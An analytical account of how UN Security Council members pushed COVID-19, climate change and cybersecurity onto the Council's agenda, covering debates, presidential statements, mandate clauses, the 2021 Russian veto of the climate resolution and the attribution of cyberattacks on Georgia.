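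Two facts count against the explanation that rivalry between the United States and China caused the Council's deadlock over COVID-19. First, during the same months, Council members regularly agreed on press lines about COVID-19 in particular countries, including calls for ceasefires and for cooperation with peacekeepers. None of those texts required anyone to accept blame. Second, the rivalry continued after the deadlock ended. Joe Biden became president in January 2021 and reversed the American withdrawal from WHO. Five weeks later, although relations were still poor, the United States and China co-sponsored a resolution that praised WHO by name. This second comparison is imperfect because five elected members had changed and a text about vaccines was easier to support. Still, the American quarrel with WHO was the most obvious obstacle to have disappeared.

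China's doubts about the Council's mandate probably mattered more than the later arguments suggest. Once the United States became the visible obstacle, China no longer needed to press those doubts, and it still got a resolution with a low threshold that dealt mostly with war zones. But China also accepted two compromises on WHO, which it would not have done if it had only wanted to keep the Council out.

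A practical approach for a sponsor is to keep the cause of a crisis out of the text and ask the Council to address only its effects on peace. France and Tunisia did this from April, but the American refusal on 8 May still delayed them by more than seven weeks, because by then even mentioning a health agency implied a judgement about who was to blame.

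## Building support without a resolution: climate change from 2007 to 2020

The Security Council first debated climate change in April 2007, but by the end of 2020 it had not adopted a resolution on it. China and Russia doubted throughout that the issue belonged before the Council, and the United States also opposed it under President Trump. Sponsors kept it before the Council through measures that were easier to obtain: debates, one presidential statement, single clauses in texts on particular regions, and a few small supporting bodies.

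### The British debate of 2007

Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired the Council's first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007, during the British presidency. At a workshop for Council members, whose report circulated that March, Britain had argued for more thematic debates like the one on HIV/AIDS, according to Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* (2007).

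Russia and China had reservations about holding the debate at all. The British concept paper seems to have dealt with most of these. It limited the discussion to effects on security, such as border disputes, migration and shortages of water, land and fish. It also recognised that other bodies had the main responsibility for climate change, above all the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which governments negotiate on emissions, and the British made clear that they were not proposing any Council action. Holbrooke had given much the same assurances in January 2000.

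More than 50 delegations spoke, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change on Peace* (2007). China's delegate said the Council had no "professional competence" in the subject. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, had already protested in its *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007). But developing countries were divided. Papua New Guinea's delegate, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. He wanted the Council to keep the subject under review, not to negotiate on emissions. Congo's delegate shared the bloc's concerns about which body should do what, but he wanted the Council to warn of the danger and leave the details to others.

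### Going through the General Assembly

The Pacific islands then took the subject to the General Assembly, whose role the Council's critics said they were defending. Twelve of them proposed a resolution, according to Climate Diplomacy, a website on climate and foreign policy. The Assembly adopted it unanimously on 3 June 2009, as IISD's *UNGA Adopts Resolution on the Security Implications of Climate Change* (2009) reported.

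In resolution 63/281, the Assembly invited "the relevant organs of the United Nations", "as appropriate and within their respective mandates", to step up their work on climate change, "including its possible security implications". Supporters of Council action could cite this as an invitation from all UN members, while opponents could cite the reference to mandates and argue that the Council's did not cover climate change.

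The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report, which he published that September as document A/64/350. It described climate change as a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes existing threats to peace worse. For example, a drought can worsen a dispute between herders and farmers in a country with a weak government and many guns, even though it may not start a war by itself.

The idea suited the Council because sponsors no longer had to show that climate change causes wars and could point to conflicts already on the Council's agenda. Opponents could also use it to argue that if climate change only multiplies other threats, the Council should deal with those threats and leave the climate to the UNFCCC.

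### How Germany got a statement in 2011

Germany held the presidency in July 2011 and wanted a presidential statement as well as a debate, so it needed all fifteen members to agree. Its concept note focused on rising seas and food shortages. The note also cited a recent statement in which the Council had asked the Secretary-General to include "contextual information" on social and economic issues in his reports when those issues were driving conflict. Germany could therefore ask members to extend a request they had already agreed to make.

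The talks were still difficult. On 19 July, the day before the debate, members were about to discuss a third draft and some still preferred no statement, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2011). Matthew Russell Lee, who covered the UN for his own site, Inner City Press, reported in *At UN on Climate, Russia Says Complex, China Speaks of Blue Seats* (2011) that China opened that morning's meeting by saying it wanted no outcome, and that Russia broke silence on the draft on the morning of the debate. A Chinese diplomat told him that the General Assembly was losing power and that its hall was already full of empty blue seats. Lee's account needs some caution because he relied partly on unnamed diplomats.

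The debate therefore began without an agreed text. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, told the Council that failing to agree on even a simple statement would be "pathetic" and "a dereliction of duty". Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon went much further than the draft, saying that climate change "is a threat to international peace and security". Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked the Council to recognize this formally. Members agreed on the text during the debate, and Germany's ambassador, Peter Wittig, read it out that afternoon.

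In the main sentence, the Council worried that the "possible adverse effects" of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain ..." to peace. The Council was using the threat multiplier idea without the term, and it hedged almost every phrase. It described climate change as something that could worsen threats, but did not call it a threat itself.

The full text of the statement is in the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011). Most of the first half reflects the opponents' position. The Council recognized that responsibility for climate change, as a sustainable development issue, lies with the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. It called the UNFCCC the "key instrument" and repeated the treaty's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which developing countries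 read as putting the main burden on rich ones. It also did not say that it would remain seized of the matter.

Supporters got an opening reminder of the Council's responsibility for peace, a sentence on states that might lose territory to the sea, and the request to the Secretary-General. Only the request called for action, and it applied only where climate change was driving conflict, making the Council's mandates harder to carry out or endangering the consolidation of peace. Members who doubted the link between climate change and security could still dispute it in each case. Stephen had also asked for a special representative on climate and security and a review of the UN's capacity to respond, but the Council granted neither.

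Wittig called it "a good day today for climate security", according to Climate Diplomacy's *Climate Security Debate Enters the Security Council*. Weinlich (2011), writing for the German Development Institute, noted that speakers seemed almost more interested in whether the Council was the right place for the debate than in the dangers themselves. In remarks published by PeaceWomen, Pacific island states called the statement a landmark and a "solid foundation", and asked again for a special representative.

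For years little came of the request to the Secretary-General, partly because his staff lacked the capacity to carry it out. The statement was more useful as a precedent. From 2018 the Council cited it in several resolutions on Somalia to support new language on climate.

### Keeping the subject going between debates

The Council did not hold another formal debate specifically on climate change until July 2018. Until then, sponsors used Arria-formula meetings, and Council presidents raised climate change at meetings on water, natural resources, the Sahel and small islands. Pakistan and Britain hosted the first Arria-formula meeting on climate change in 2013, although Pakistan had spoken against the 2007 debate on behalf of the developing-country bloc.

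Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2021) describes the later Arria-formula meetings as a planned effort to keep up momentum. Some hosts were about to join the Council, such as the Netherlands and Peru in December 2017. Because elected members leave when their terms end, the campaign needed new members to continue it. Sweden, the Dominican Republic, Germany and Niger each used a presidency between 2018 and 2020 to hold a formal debate.

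### One clause on Lake Chad

In its texts on particular regions, the Council at first mentioned climate change only as background and did not ask anyone to act on it. In 2009 it listed climate change among West Africa's development challenges, and from 2012 it regularly linked the Sahel's problems to the "adverse effects of climate and ecological changes".

This changed in 2017, soon after Sweden joined the Council and began pressing for such language systematically. In a January presidential statement on West Africa, the Council mentioned a need for "adequate risk assessments and risk management strategies" on climate change. In early March, Council members visited Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria, where Boko Haram had caused a humanitarian crisis. Niger's president, Mahamadou Issoufou, told them that Boko Haram would not have taken root if Lake Chad had not shrunk, and that the lake had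 lost 90 percent of its surface since the 1960s. His argument was plausible but incomplete, since the lake had been shrinking for decades before Boko Haram's uprising began in 2009.

The Council adopted resolution 2349 on 31 March. It deals mostly with terrorism, humanitarian aid and human rights. The climate clause is paragraph 26, under the heading "Root Causes and Development", in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2349 (2017)* (2017). In it the Council:

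- accepts that "climate change and ecological changes among other factors" are harming the region's stability;
- names the ways this happens, "including through water scarcity, drought, desertification, land degradation, and food insecurity";
- calls for "adequate risk assessments and risk management strategies" from both governments and the UN.

The phrase "among other factors" made the clause easy to accept, because Council members did not have to agree on how much climate change mattered. The Council asked for studies and plans but set no deadline and provided no money.

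The vote was unanimous, but the UN Security Council's *Peace and security in Africa* (2017), the record of the meeting, shows that several members were unhappy. Russia said the British had rushed the text because their presidency ended that day, and it wanted a mention of foreign interference in Libya. Egypt and Bolivia complained about how the negotiations had been run. None of the three objected to the climate clause. Russia said it had voted in favor partly because the language was acceptable to the region's representatives. The African members had worked on the draft with the four governments, and Ethiopia's delegate spoke of "climate-change-induced environmental challenges" in the region. At that stage, a permanent member could have stopped the clause only by vetoing a resolution that supported four African governments against Boko Haram.

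Climate Home News' *Climate change affecting stability across West Africa and Sahel* described the resolution as linking the lake's shrinking to the rise of Boko Haram, but the clause in paragraph 26 mentions neither.

### The texts that copied it

Diplomats then reused the clause, with small changes, for one country after another:

| Text | Subject | What the Council did with the clause |
|---|---|---|
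| Presidential statement 2018/3, January 2018 | West Africa and the Sahel | Repeated it almost word for word |
| Resolution 2408, March 2018 | Somalia | Added natural disasters and cited the 2011 statement |
| Resolution 2423, June 2018 | Mali | Put it in the preamble, with a related paragraph in the operative part |
| Resolution 2429, July 2018 | Darfur | Asked the Secretary-General to report on the risk assessments |
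| Resolution 2448, December 2018 | Central African Republic | Added a call for long-term strategies |
| Resolution 2457, February 2019 | African Union initiative to end wars | Applied it to "a number of" African states |
| Resolution 2524, June 2020 | Sudan | Kept it in the preamble |
| Resolution 2567, March 2021 | South Sudan | Asked for "comprehensive" risk assessments |
| Resolution 2576, May 2021 | Iraq | Asked for assessments by Iraq's government, with UN support |

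Security Council Report's compilation lists nine resolutions and presidential statements that mentioned climate change before 2017, and 27 from 2017 to 2020. Nearly all the regional texts were about Africa. Members tried and failed to include climate language in texts on Haiti in 2019 and Iraq in 2020.

Opponents could also weaken the clause when a text came up for renewal. In 2018 the Council recognized the "adverse effects of climate change" on Mali's stability. In 2019 it only asked for risk assessments, moved "climate change" to the end of a list that began with ecological changes and natural disasters, and dropped the related operative paragraph. By then the Trump administration had joined China and Russia in contesting such language in some country texts, which probably explains the change.

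UN missions are more likely to get staff and money for a task in the operative part of a resolution than for one in the preamble, where most of the climate clauses were.

### What research says about climate and war

China and Russia accepted that climate change could worsen particular conflicts but said there was no evidence that it directly causes conflict. In February 2021 Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, warned that treating climate change as the root cause of insecurity would mean missing the true causes.

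*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, published in *Nature* in 2019 by Katharine Mach and colleagues, examined how far specialists agree about the link between climate and conflict. The team interviewed about a dozen leading researchers from several disciplines, then brought them together to discuss their answers. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of how much conflict risk it had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 percent. But they ranked it low among the causes, below poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a history of violence. They expected its influence to grow, and put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13 percent with about 2°C of warming and 26 percent with about 4°C. All these figures are expert judgments, and the experts were least sure about how climate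 leads to conflict.

Reviews of individual studies also show mixed results. Sakaguchi, Varughese and Auld found in *Climate wars?* (2017) that 62.3 percent of the studies they reviewed linked climate variables to more conflict. This figure is a count of papers, so it does not show how strong the effect is. They called for more research on how the effect arises.

*Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the most serious criticism of the field, that researchers concentrate on places that have already had violence, especially in Africa, and on places where data are easy to get. If they rarely study countries that had droughts and stayed peaceful, they will tend to overstate the link between climate and conflict and learn little about how societies avoid violence. The Council's own texts have a similar bias, because the Council mostly attached the clause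 to countries already at war or recovering from one.

Russia and China were therefore right that climate change is rarely the main cause of a war, but few sponsors had claimed it was. The evidence supports the words "among other factors" much better than it supports Ban's flat statement of 2011. It also supports asking for risk assessments, because the effect of climate change on conflict seems to vary a lot from place to place.

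### Supporting bodies

To help carry out those assessments, the UN's political department, development programme and environment programme set up the Climate Security Mechanism in 2018, a small team that advises UN missions and agencies. The team wrote a common guide to analyzing climate risks, with a checklist of questions and a list of data sources. Governments fund it voluntarily, because getting the money from the UN's regular budget was politically impossible.

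Germany and Nauru founded the Group of Friends on Climate and Security in August 2018. It grew from 27 states to 57, plus the European Union, by May 2021. States could join without signing its joint position, and only 36 members had signed. The group gave governments without a Council seat a way to stay involved, and it kept asking for a special representative, as Nauru had in 2011.

A third body, for Council members themselves, came out of a failed attempt at a resolution.

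### The German draft of 2020

When Germany campaigned for its 2019–2020 Council seat, it promised to make climate and security a priority. Before its July 2020 presidency, it spent several weeks working on a draft resolution with nine other members: Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Estonia, France, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Together the ten had one vote more than they needed, so only a veto could block the draft.

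The draft asked the Secretary-General to:

- report on climate and security within six months, and every two years after that;
- appoint a special representative to coordinate the UN's work on the subject;
- identify climate and security advisers for UN missions where they were needed.

China and Russia did not support the draft, but the United States opposed it most strongly. Its ambassador, Kelly Craft, reportedly said that Washington had ordered her mission to block any general text on climate and security. Germany and its partners shelved the draft well before the debate on 24 July and never put it to a vote.

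They saved one part of it that did not need a resolution. At the debate, Germany announced an expert group on climate risks in countries on the Council's agenda, and in August the ten members wrote to the Secretary-General to explain how the group would work. China and Russia objected that the Council had never approved it, so the ten agreed to call it the Informal Expert Group "of Members of the Security Council" rather than "of the Security Council". China and Russia also opposed letting the Climate Security Mechanism act as the group's secretariat, so in 2021 the two chairs were doing that work themselves.

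All fifteen members came to the first meeting, on Somalia, in November 2020. Russia attended as an observer, and China wrote to the chairs beforehand that sending an expert did not mean it had joined the group. Later meetings covered the Sahel and South Sudan, and Russia attended neither. The group could not adopt anything, but it let the diplomats who negotiated texts on individual countries question UN officials about climate risks there.

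The United States changed sides after Joe Biden took office, joining the expert group in March 2021 and the Group of Friends in April. Twelve of the Council's fifteen members now supported a Council role. In June, Security Council Report suggested that 2021 could be a good year to revive the German draft, probably in a weaker form.

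## Deciding whether to force a vote: the 2021 climate veto and what followed

On 13 December 2021 Russia vetoed the first general resolution on climate change and security that the Council had voted on. Germany had withheld its own draft in 2020 under threat of a veto. Ireland and Niger put theirs to a vote, although Russia had refused to negotiate since October and France had urged Ireland to avoid a confrontation.

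### Three months of negotiation

Ireland and Niger, elected members that chaired the informal expert group on climate, based their text on the German draft, with help from Kenya and Norway. All fifteen Council members except China, India and Russia took part in the early talks, according to *Can the UN Security Council Agree on a Climate Security Resolution?* (Pradhan, Eberle and Gowan, 2021).

Ireland held a high-level open debate on 23 September, during its presidency. The two sponsors then circulated a zero draft, read through it with all fifteen members on 30 September and held a single round of negotiations on 11 October. According to Security Council Report, twelve members wanted only minor changes in that round, while China had "strong reservations" about the need for a resolution and Russia said it would not engage any further on the text. India and Russia also worried that the Council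 might one day use climate change to justify coercive measures.

The sponsors still had some reason for hope. As Pradhan and colleagues pointed out that month, China wanted to be seen as a leader on climate change and might abstain to protect that image. Russia had never vetoed a thematic resolution and might not want to block this one alone. But Pradhan and colleagues reported that other members thought concessions on particular paragraphs would be almost useless if either country objected in principle.

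Time was also short. Niger would hold the presidency in December, the last month of its term, and Brazil, another skeptic, would join the Council in January.

On 29 November the sponsors put the draft under a silence procedure. China, India and Russia broke silence with nearly identical letters. They wrote that there was "no clear scientific background" for equating climate change with security concerns, and that the subject belonged in the UNFCCC process, where every member state has a say. The next day Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, told reporters that it might be very dangerous to bring climate to the Council and apply a mechanism such as Chapter VII.

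Ireland and Niger met the Russians several times over the following days, and apparently met all three objectors on 6 December. They seem to have been trying to win support for the text more than to rewrite it. They did remove one provision, which called on the Secretary-General to consider appointing a special representative for climate and security. This was a fairly small concession, because some Council members already feared that another envoy would duplicate existing ones. It also did not address the main complaint, that the Council should not have a general text on climate at all. The sponsors put the draft in blue the same day.

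On 9 December Russia circulated an alternative text on the Sahel that mentioned "environmental deterioration, including climate change". Most of it repeated language the Council had already agreed, including parts of resolution 2349 on Lake Chad. Security Council Report describes the text as a draft presidential statement, but by the day of the vote Russia and China were calling it a draft resolution, and China was inviting other UN members to co-sponsor it.

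### What the draft asked for

The final draft, which Security Council Report reproduces as S/2021/990, has 17 operative paragraphs. Most of them concern what UN staff should study and report. The Council would have:

- requested one report within two years on the security effects of climate change in countries and regions already on its agenda;
- requested the Secretary-General to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies and to cover it in his regular reports;
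- encouraged UN missions to take on climate security staff, as the mission in Somalia had done;
- requested training for peacekeeping personnel, "within existing resources";
- welcomed the informal expert group.

This text was weaker than Germany's, which had asked for regular reports. The drafters also acknowledged in the preamble that the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement were the primary forums for negotiating the global response to climate change. The paragraph on the expert group may have mattered more than it appears to, because the group lacked Council approval and the paragraph would have provided it.

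The UN press release *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* mistakenly states twice that the Council was acting under Chapter VII when it rejected the draft. The draft does not mention Chapter VII and contains no threat determination. Its strongest phrase, "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability", is in the preamble, in a passage that begins with "potentially". The Council would have "decided" only to remain actively seized of the matter. Anyone who relies on the press release will think Russia vetoed the kind of coercive text it said it feared.

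### The vote and the explanations

Twelve members voted in favor, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Neither China nor Russia had announced its position beforehand, though Russia had apparently indicated privately that it would veto the draft, according to Security Council Report.

The draft had 113 co-sponsors, more than any earlier draft except the Ebola resolution. Nine were Council members. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) reports that some other states tried to sign after the deadline. The sponsors included Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Mauritania and Niger, all in the region covered by Russia's alternative text. But Somalia, South Sudan, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not sign, although the draft names them among the places where the Council had already raised climate risks. Several large developing countries,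 including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa, did not sign either.

Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, asked about "the 80 countries that did not support the draft resolution". Eighty UN members had not co-sponsored the draft, but they included France, Kenya and Vietnam, which had just voted for it.

In the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2021), Nebenzia repeated his earlier warning about missing the real causes of conflicts. He also called the draft a "ticking time bomb", saying it would give governments a pretext to put almost any country on the Council's agenda. This is a weak objection to the text, since the main report would have covered only places already on the agenda, and any member with nine votes can already add a country. His doubt that peacekeepers could produce good climate analysis after a short training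 course was a stronger objection. The draft asked missions for more analysis but provided no money for it.

India's ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, accepted that climate change may have worsened conflicts in the Sahel, but his main concern was who would make the decisions (Tirumurti 2021, *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*, India's own text of the speech). All states take part in the UNFCCC and decide by consensus, whereas in the Council a few states, some of them large historical emitters, could decide without most developing countries. He also accused rich countries of raising security concerns to hide their failure to deliver promised climate finance.

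Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, said it was "far from clear" how climate change leads to security risks, and that countries in conflict needed practical help more than written reports. He then suggested that the Council monitor whether developed countries were meeting their climate obligations. Crisis Group took this as a dig at the Western sponsors. That seems right, since China had just argued that climate policy belonged outside the Council.

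Kenya voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, said Kenya supported the aim but saw a "profound risk" in adopting such a text without broad agreement. A month earlier, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, African governments had accepted a disappointing outcome for the sake of consensus. Kimani said that in Glasgow some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed the retreat from earlier commitments, and asked what they could promise in New York that they could not promise there. He also thought the sponsors could have included some of the objectors' arguments, and offered to work on Russia's text.

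Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, answered the claim that climate change belonged to other bodies by asking why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when the World Health Organization existed. None of the three objectors addressed the comparison in the speeches that followed.

### Was it right to force the vote?

Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, said the sponsors had not expected a veto when they started, but that bringing the draft forward was still right. She argued that the process had consolidated support for later work. SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, called the veto predictable but thought the resolution was still important to put forward, because its main purpose was symbolic. The vote showed how few governments on the Council were opposed.

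The sponsors also saw no advantage in waiting. Russia had stopped negotiating two months earlier and showed little sign of resuming in January, when Niger, which supported the draft, would leave the Council and Brazil, which opposed it, would join. Germany's decision not to force a vote in 2020 had not made Russia more flexible.

Public pressure may have influenced China's vote. Council members, apparently including the United States, had warned China that voting against the draft could damage its image in climate diplomacy. Russia was evidently less worried about its image, and its veto alone was enough to block the draft.

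France thought a veto would set back the Council's discussions of climate security, while the United States seems to have favored a tougher line toward Russia. The Quincy Institute's *Climate Change Resolution Fails to Pass UN Security Council* (2022) found some of the objections valid, including the Council's limited representation and the risk of enabling coercive interventions. It recommended piecemeal steps instead. SIPRI wrote that the two sides had largely been talking past each other. The timetable supports that criticism, since the sponsors drafted the text with governments that already agreed with them and then held one round of talks with everyone.

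It is less clear that the vote closed off a compromise on the Sahel. Russia circulated its text four days before a vote that the sponsors had already scheduled, and several members saw it as a ploy. The text mostly repeated agreed language, so it would have added little for countries in the region. Its value would have been political, since China, India and Russia would have endorsed a text that linked climate change to the stability of a whole region. The Council could have adopted both texts. Members discussed the Russian one half-heartedly in the week after the veto and abandoned the talks by the end of the year. Ireland and Niger had little to lose by negotiating seriously on the Russian text, and doing so could have tested Russia's sincerity.

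### Climate language in 2022

SIPRI had feared that the vote would harden the opponents' position, and negotiations on climate language did become more difficult in 2022. Security Council Report followed them through the year:

| Text | What happened to the climate language |
|---|---|
| South Sudan mission, March | The Council added a task in the operative part, assessing climate risks; China and Russia abstained |
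| Afghanistan mission, March | Norway proposed reporting on climate risks; members settled on "drought", a word suggested by the United Arab Emirates |
| Somalia mission, October | The Council dropped a request for updates on climate programs; China abstained |
| Presidential statements on West Africa, Central Africa and cooperation with the African Union | Members disagreed about climate language, and the Council issued none of them |
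| Presidential statement on Africa, August | China, the sponsor, included climate; the text links it to "stability" and "food security" but not to "security" |

Climate language fared better in mission mandates than in presidential statements. As with the Lake Chad clause in 2017, a permanent member that disliked the language could block it only by vetoing the whole text. Brazil and India voted to renew the mission in Mali even though they criticized the mandate's climate clause in their speeches. Any one member can block a presidential statement, and doing so has fewer consequences than vetoing a mandate. The number of presidential statements that mentioned climate change fell from four in 2021 to one in 2022.

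In December 2022 Gabon and India tried to trade concessions on two draft statements. India wanted a presidential statement on counter-terrorism, but Gabon kept objecting under the silence procedure because the draft did not mention climate. India apparently dropped its opposition to the climate language in Gabon's own draft, on cooperation with the African Union, and Gabon let India's statement through. Russia then objected to Gabon's draft, and it was not adopted.

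The veto was probably not the only reason for the harder line, because Brazil had also joined the Council and would have done so without the vote. But members had accepted similar language in the 2021 statements, and India objected more assertively after the vote than before it, which fits SIPRI's prediction.

In later mandates, the Council kept most of the climate language it had introduced since 2018 but dropped some, according to Funnemark, Ali and Rosvold's *Climate Security Language in UN Peace Operation's Mandates*, which concluded that a clause needs an active penholder to survive. A clause also lapses when the Council ends the mission, as it did in Mali in 2023.

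The expert group, which no member could veto, met six times in 2022, up from three in 2021. It held its four meetings on particular countries and regions about a month before the relevant mandates came up for renewal, so that members would have the information when they negotiated.

After the veto, some diplomats suggested taking a similar text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Crisis Group thought the Assembly could call for a wider survey of climate risks but warned that its resolutions tend to have a lower profile and can be bland. The Assembly's most important step on climate in this period concerned law rather than security. In March 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, it asked the International Court of Justice what states are obliged to do about climate change. The court answered in July 2025 that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to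 the climate system.

### The joint pledges and the American reversal

India left the Council at the end of 2022. The Global Observatory's *Climate Change in the Security Council* (2023) expected Brazil's new government to be somewhat more open to the subject and several of the new members to be supportive. But nobody revived the resolution. Africanews' *Climate crisis* (2023) reported that in March 2023 Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates made joint pledges to prioritize climate, peace and security during their terms. Unlike a resolution, these pledges did not need the other members' agreement.

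Other members signed up, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the end of 2024, 14 current and incoming members supported the pledges, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 30 December 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Malta* (2024). Supporters make joint public statements just before Council meetings on other subjects, explaining how climate change affects the country or issue under discussion. They did this six times between March and September 2025, before meetings on Yemen, Libya and South Sudan among others, and again in February 2026, on Libya.

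A new government can drop the pledges its predecessor made. Ten of the members that signed in December 2024 had seats in 2025. Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) shows that nine of them still supported the pledges in November. The exception was the United States, where Donald Trump had returned to office. Supporters still had the nine votes needed for a resolution, but three permanent members now had strong reservations about the subject, one more than in 2021.

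The Council held its first formal climate meeting of 2025 on 6 November, under Sierra Leone's presidency. In 2021 the American ambassador had told the Council that the climate crisis was a security crisis. At the 2025 meeting, the American representative said his country wanted to bring the UN "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to peace and security, according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. He also defended Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

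Sierra Leone had widened the subject to include the damage that wars do to the environment. In 2021 Nebenzia had complained that Western governments ignored this damage and said that Russia was ready to raise it. But in 2025 the Russian representative objected to this subject too, saying that the links lacked scientific support and that related measures might interfere in states' internal affairs. The war in Ukraine is one likely reason, since Denmark's delegate used the meeting to describe the environmental damage Russia was doing there.

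China took a milder position than either of them. Its delegate said that climate disasters had worsened instability in the Sahel and Central Africa, and suggested that the Council examine the connection case by case in conflicts already on its agenda. That is close to what China said when it abstained in 2021, and it is compatible with the clauses in mission mandates.

Those clauses are now the main result of the campaign. *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers 2026), a policy brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies, found that climate is reflected in 11 missions, even though the Council has never adopted a formal thematic mandate on it. This figure tracks the spread of the language, so it doesn't measure how much the missions do about climate.

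Kyed and Chambers advise Denmark, an elected member for 2025 and 2026, and its allies to protect the existing language and not to seek a thematic resolution for now. In extracts published by the Planetary Security Initiative, they say the Trump administration is probably a bigger obstacle than China, which increasingly acknowledges climate-related risks, especially when African governments raise them. They also suggest writing about floods, droughts or food shortages instead of "climate change" in some cases, much as Council members did for Afghanistan in 2022.

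## Moving from informal to formal meetings: cybersecurity

Supporters of Council action on climate change twice failed to get a general resolution adopted. Governments that wanted the Council to take up cyberattacks do not seem to have sought one. They started with informal meetings in 2016 and got formal debates in 2021 and 2024. The Council still has no agreed text on cybersecurity as a subject of its own.

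Most of the meetings below appear in Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2021) and Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2024).

| Date | Convener | Format | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2016 | Spain and Senegal | Arria-formula meeting | First informal meeting entirely on cybersecurity |
| 31 March 2017 | Ukraine | Arria-formula meeting on "hybrid wars" | Discussion of cyberattacks alongside propaganda and military pressure |
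| 5 March 2020 | Estonia, with the United Kingdom and the United States | "Any other business" | The three blamed Russia for attacks on Georgia; no Council text |
| 22 May 2020 | Estonia | Arria-formula meeting | Russia stayed away |
| 26 August 2020 | Indonesia | Arria-formula meeting | Russia attended but opposed a Council role |
| 29 June 2021 | Estonia | High-level open debate, by video | First formal meeting on the subject; no agreed text |
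| December 2021 | Estonia and the United Kingdom | Arria-formula meeting | Further discussion |
| 4 April 2024 | South Korea, with Japan and the United States | Arria-formula meeting | Proposals that South Korea used in June |
| 20 June 2024 | South Korea | High-level open debate | Almost 70 speakers; no agreed text |
| 8 November 2024 | United States, with five other members | Formal briefing on ransomware | Joint statement by some 50 countries outside the meeting |

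### The first informal meetings

Before 2016 the Council had mostly discussed the internet as a tool that terrorists used to recruit, raise money and plan attacks. On 21 November that year Ukraine hosted an Arria-formula meeting on physical and digital terrorist attacks against critical infrastructure, the services a society depends on, such as power and water. The following February, during Ukraine's presidency, the Council adopted a resolution on protecting such infrastructure from terrorists. The Council acted quickly, but the resolution was aimed at terrorists, whom no member had to defend.

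Spain and Senegal chose a harder subject a week later, the part that cyberattacks might play in political or military tensions. Their concept note, which Security Council Report's *Open Arria-formula Meeting on Cybersecurity* (2016) summarizes, asked whether the Council was getting enough "contextual information" about this. Germany had won agreement on the same phrase in the climate statement of 2011. The briefers were a telecoms executive and the head of a foundation that works on technology and peace. (Security Council Report's 2021 summary dates the meeting to 23 November, but the preview it published at the time gives the 28th.)

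Elected members hosted all the informal meetings on such subjects until May 2021, when China held one on emerging technologies. China suggested that the Council pay more attention to how these technologies affected the issues already on its agenda, so it evidently did not oppose all Council discussion of technology.

### Naming Russia in the Georgian case

On 28 October 2019, hackers attacked web hosting companies in Georgia and defaced websites belonging to the government, courts, media and businesses. Almost four months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded "with the highest level of probability" that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible, according to the UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020).

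Georgia, which had no seat on the Council, wrote to it that February, and on 5 March Estonia raised the matter under "any other business". Estonia's ambassador, Sven Jürgenson, then read reporters a joint statement with the United Kingdom and the United States. In the statement, quoted in Civil.ge's *At UN Security Council, Estonia, UK, U.S. Condemn Russian Cyberattack on Georgia* (2020), the three members blamed the GRU for the attacks and called them part of a "long-running campaign" against Georgia. Belgium, also on the Council, condemned Russia separately.

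Russia denied the accusation and said there was no evidence for it. The Council itself took no position.

Chatham House's *Estonia's Crucial Role in Tackling Growing Cyber Threats* (2020) welcomed the episode as a precedent for bringing attribution, the naming of whoever is behind a cyberattack, to the Council. The precedent was modest, because although three governments accused Russia directly and gave the accusation more publicity, Russia could deny it as easily inside the Council as outside. *Cyber stability and international security*, from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, overstates the step by referring to a "formal meeting", since "any other business" belongs to the Council's closed consultations.

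### What the Council would need to know to name a state

Before naming a state, Council members would want to know four things:

1. Where the attack came from. Attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries and can copy another group's methods.
2. Which people or group carried it out.
3. What connects them to a government. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for its own agencies and for groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It does not answer for every hacker on its territory.
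4. How much harm the attack did, and whether that harm endangers international peace.

The third, attribution, is usually the hardest. In a 2015 report, experts from twenty governments, including Russia and the United States, warned that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations should be substantiated. The best evidence often comes from intelligence agencies, which do not want to reveal how they got it. In the Georgian case, Britain published its conclusion and its level of confidence, but a skeptical government had to take much of the rest on trust.

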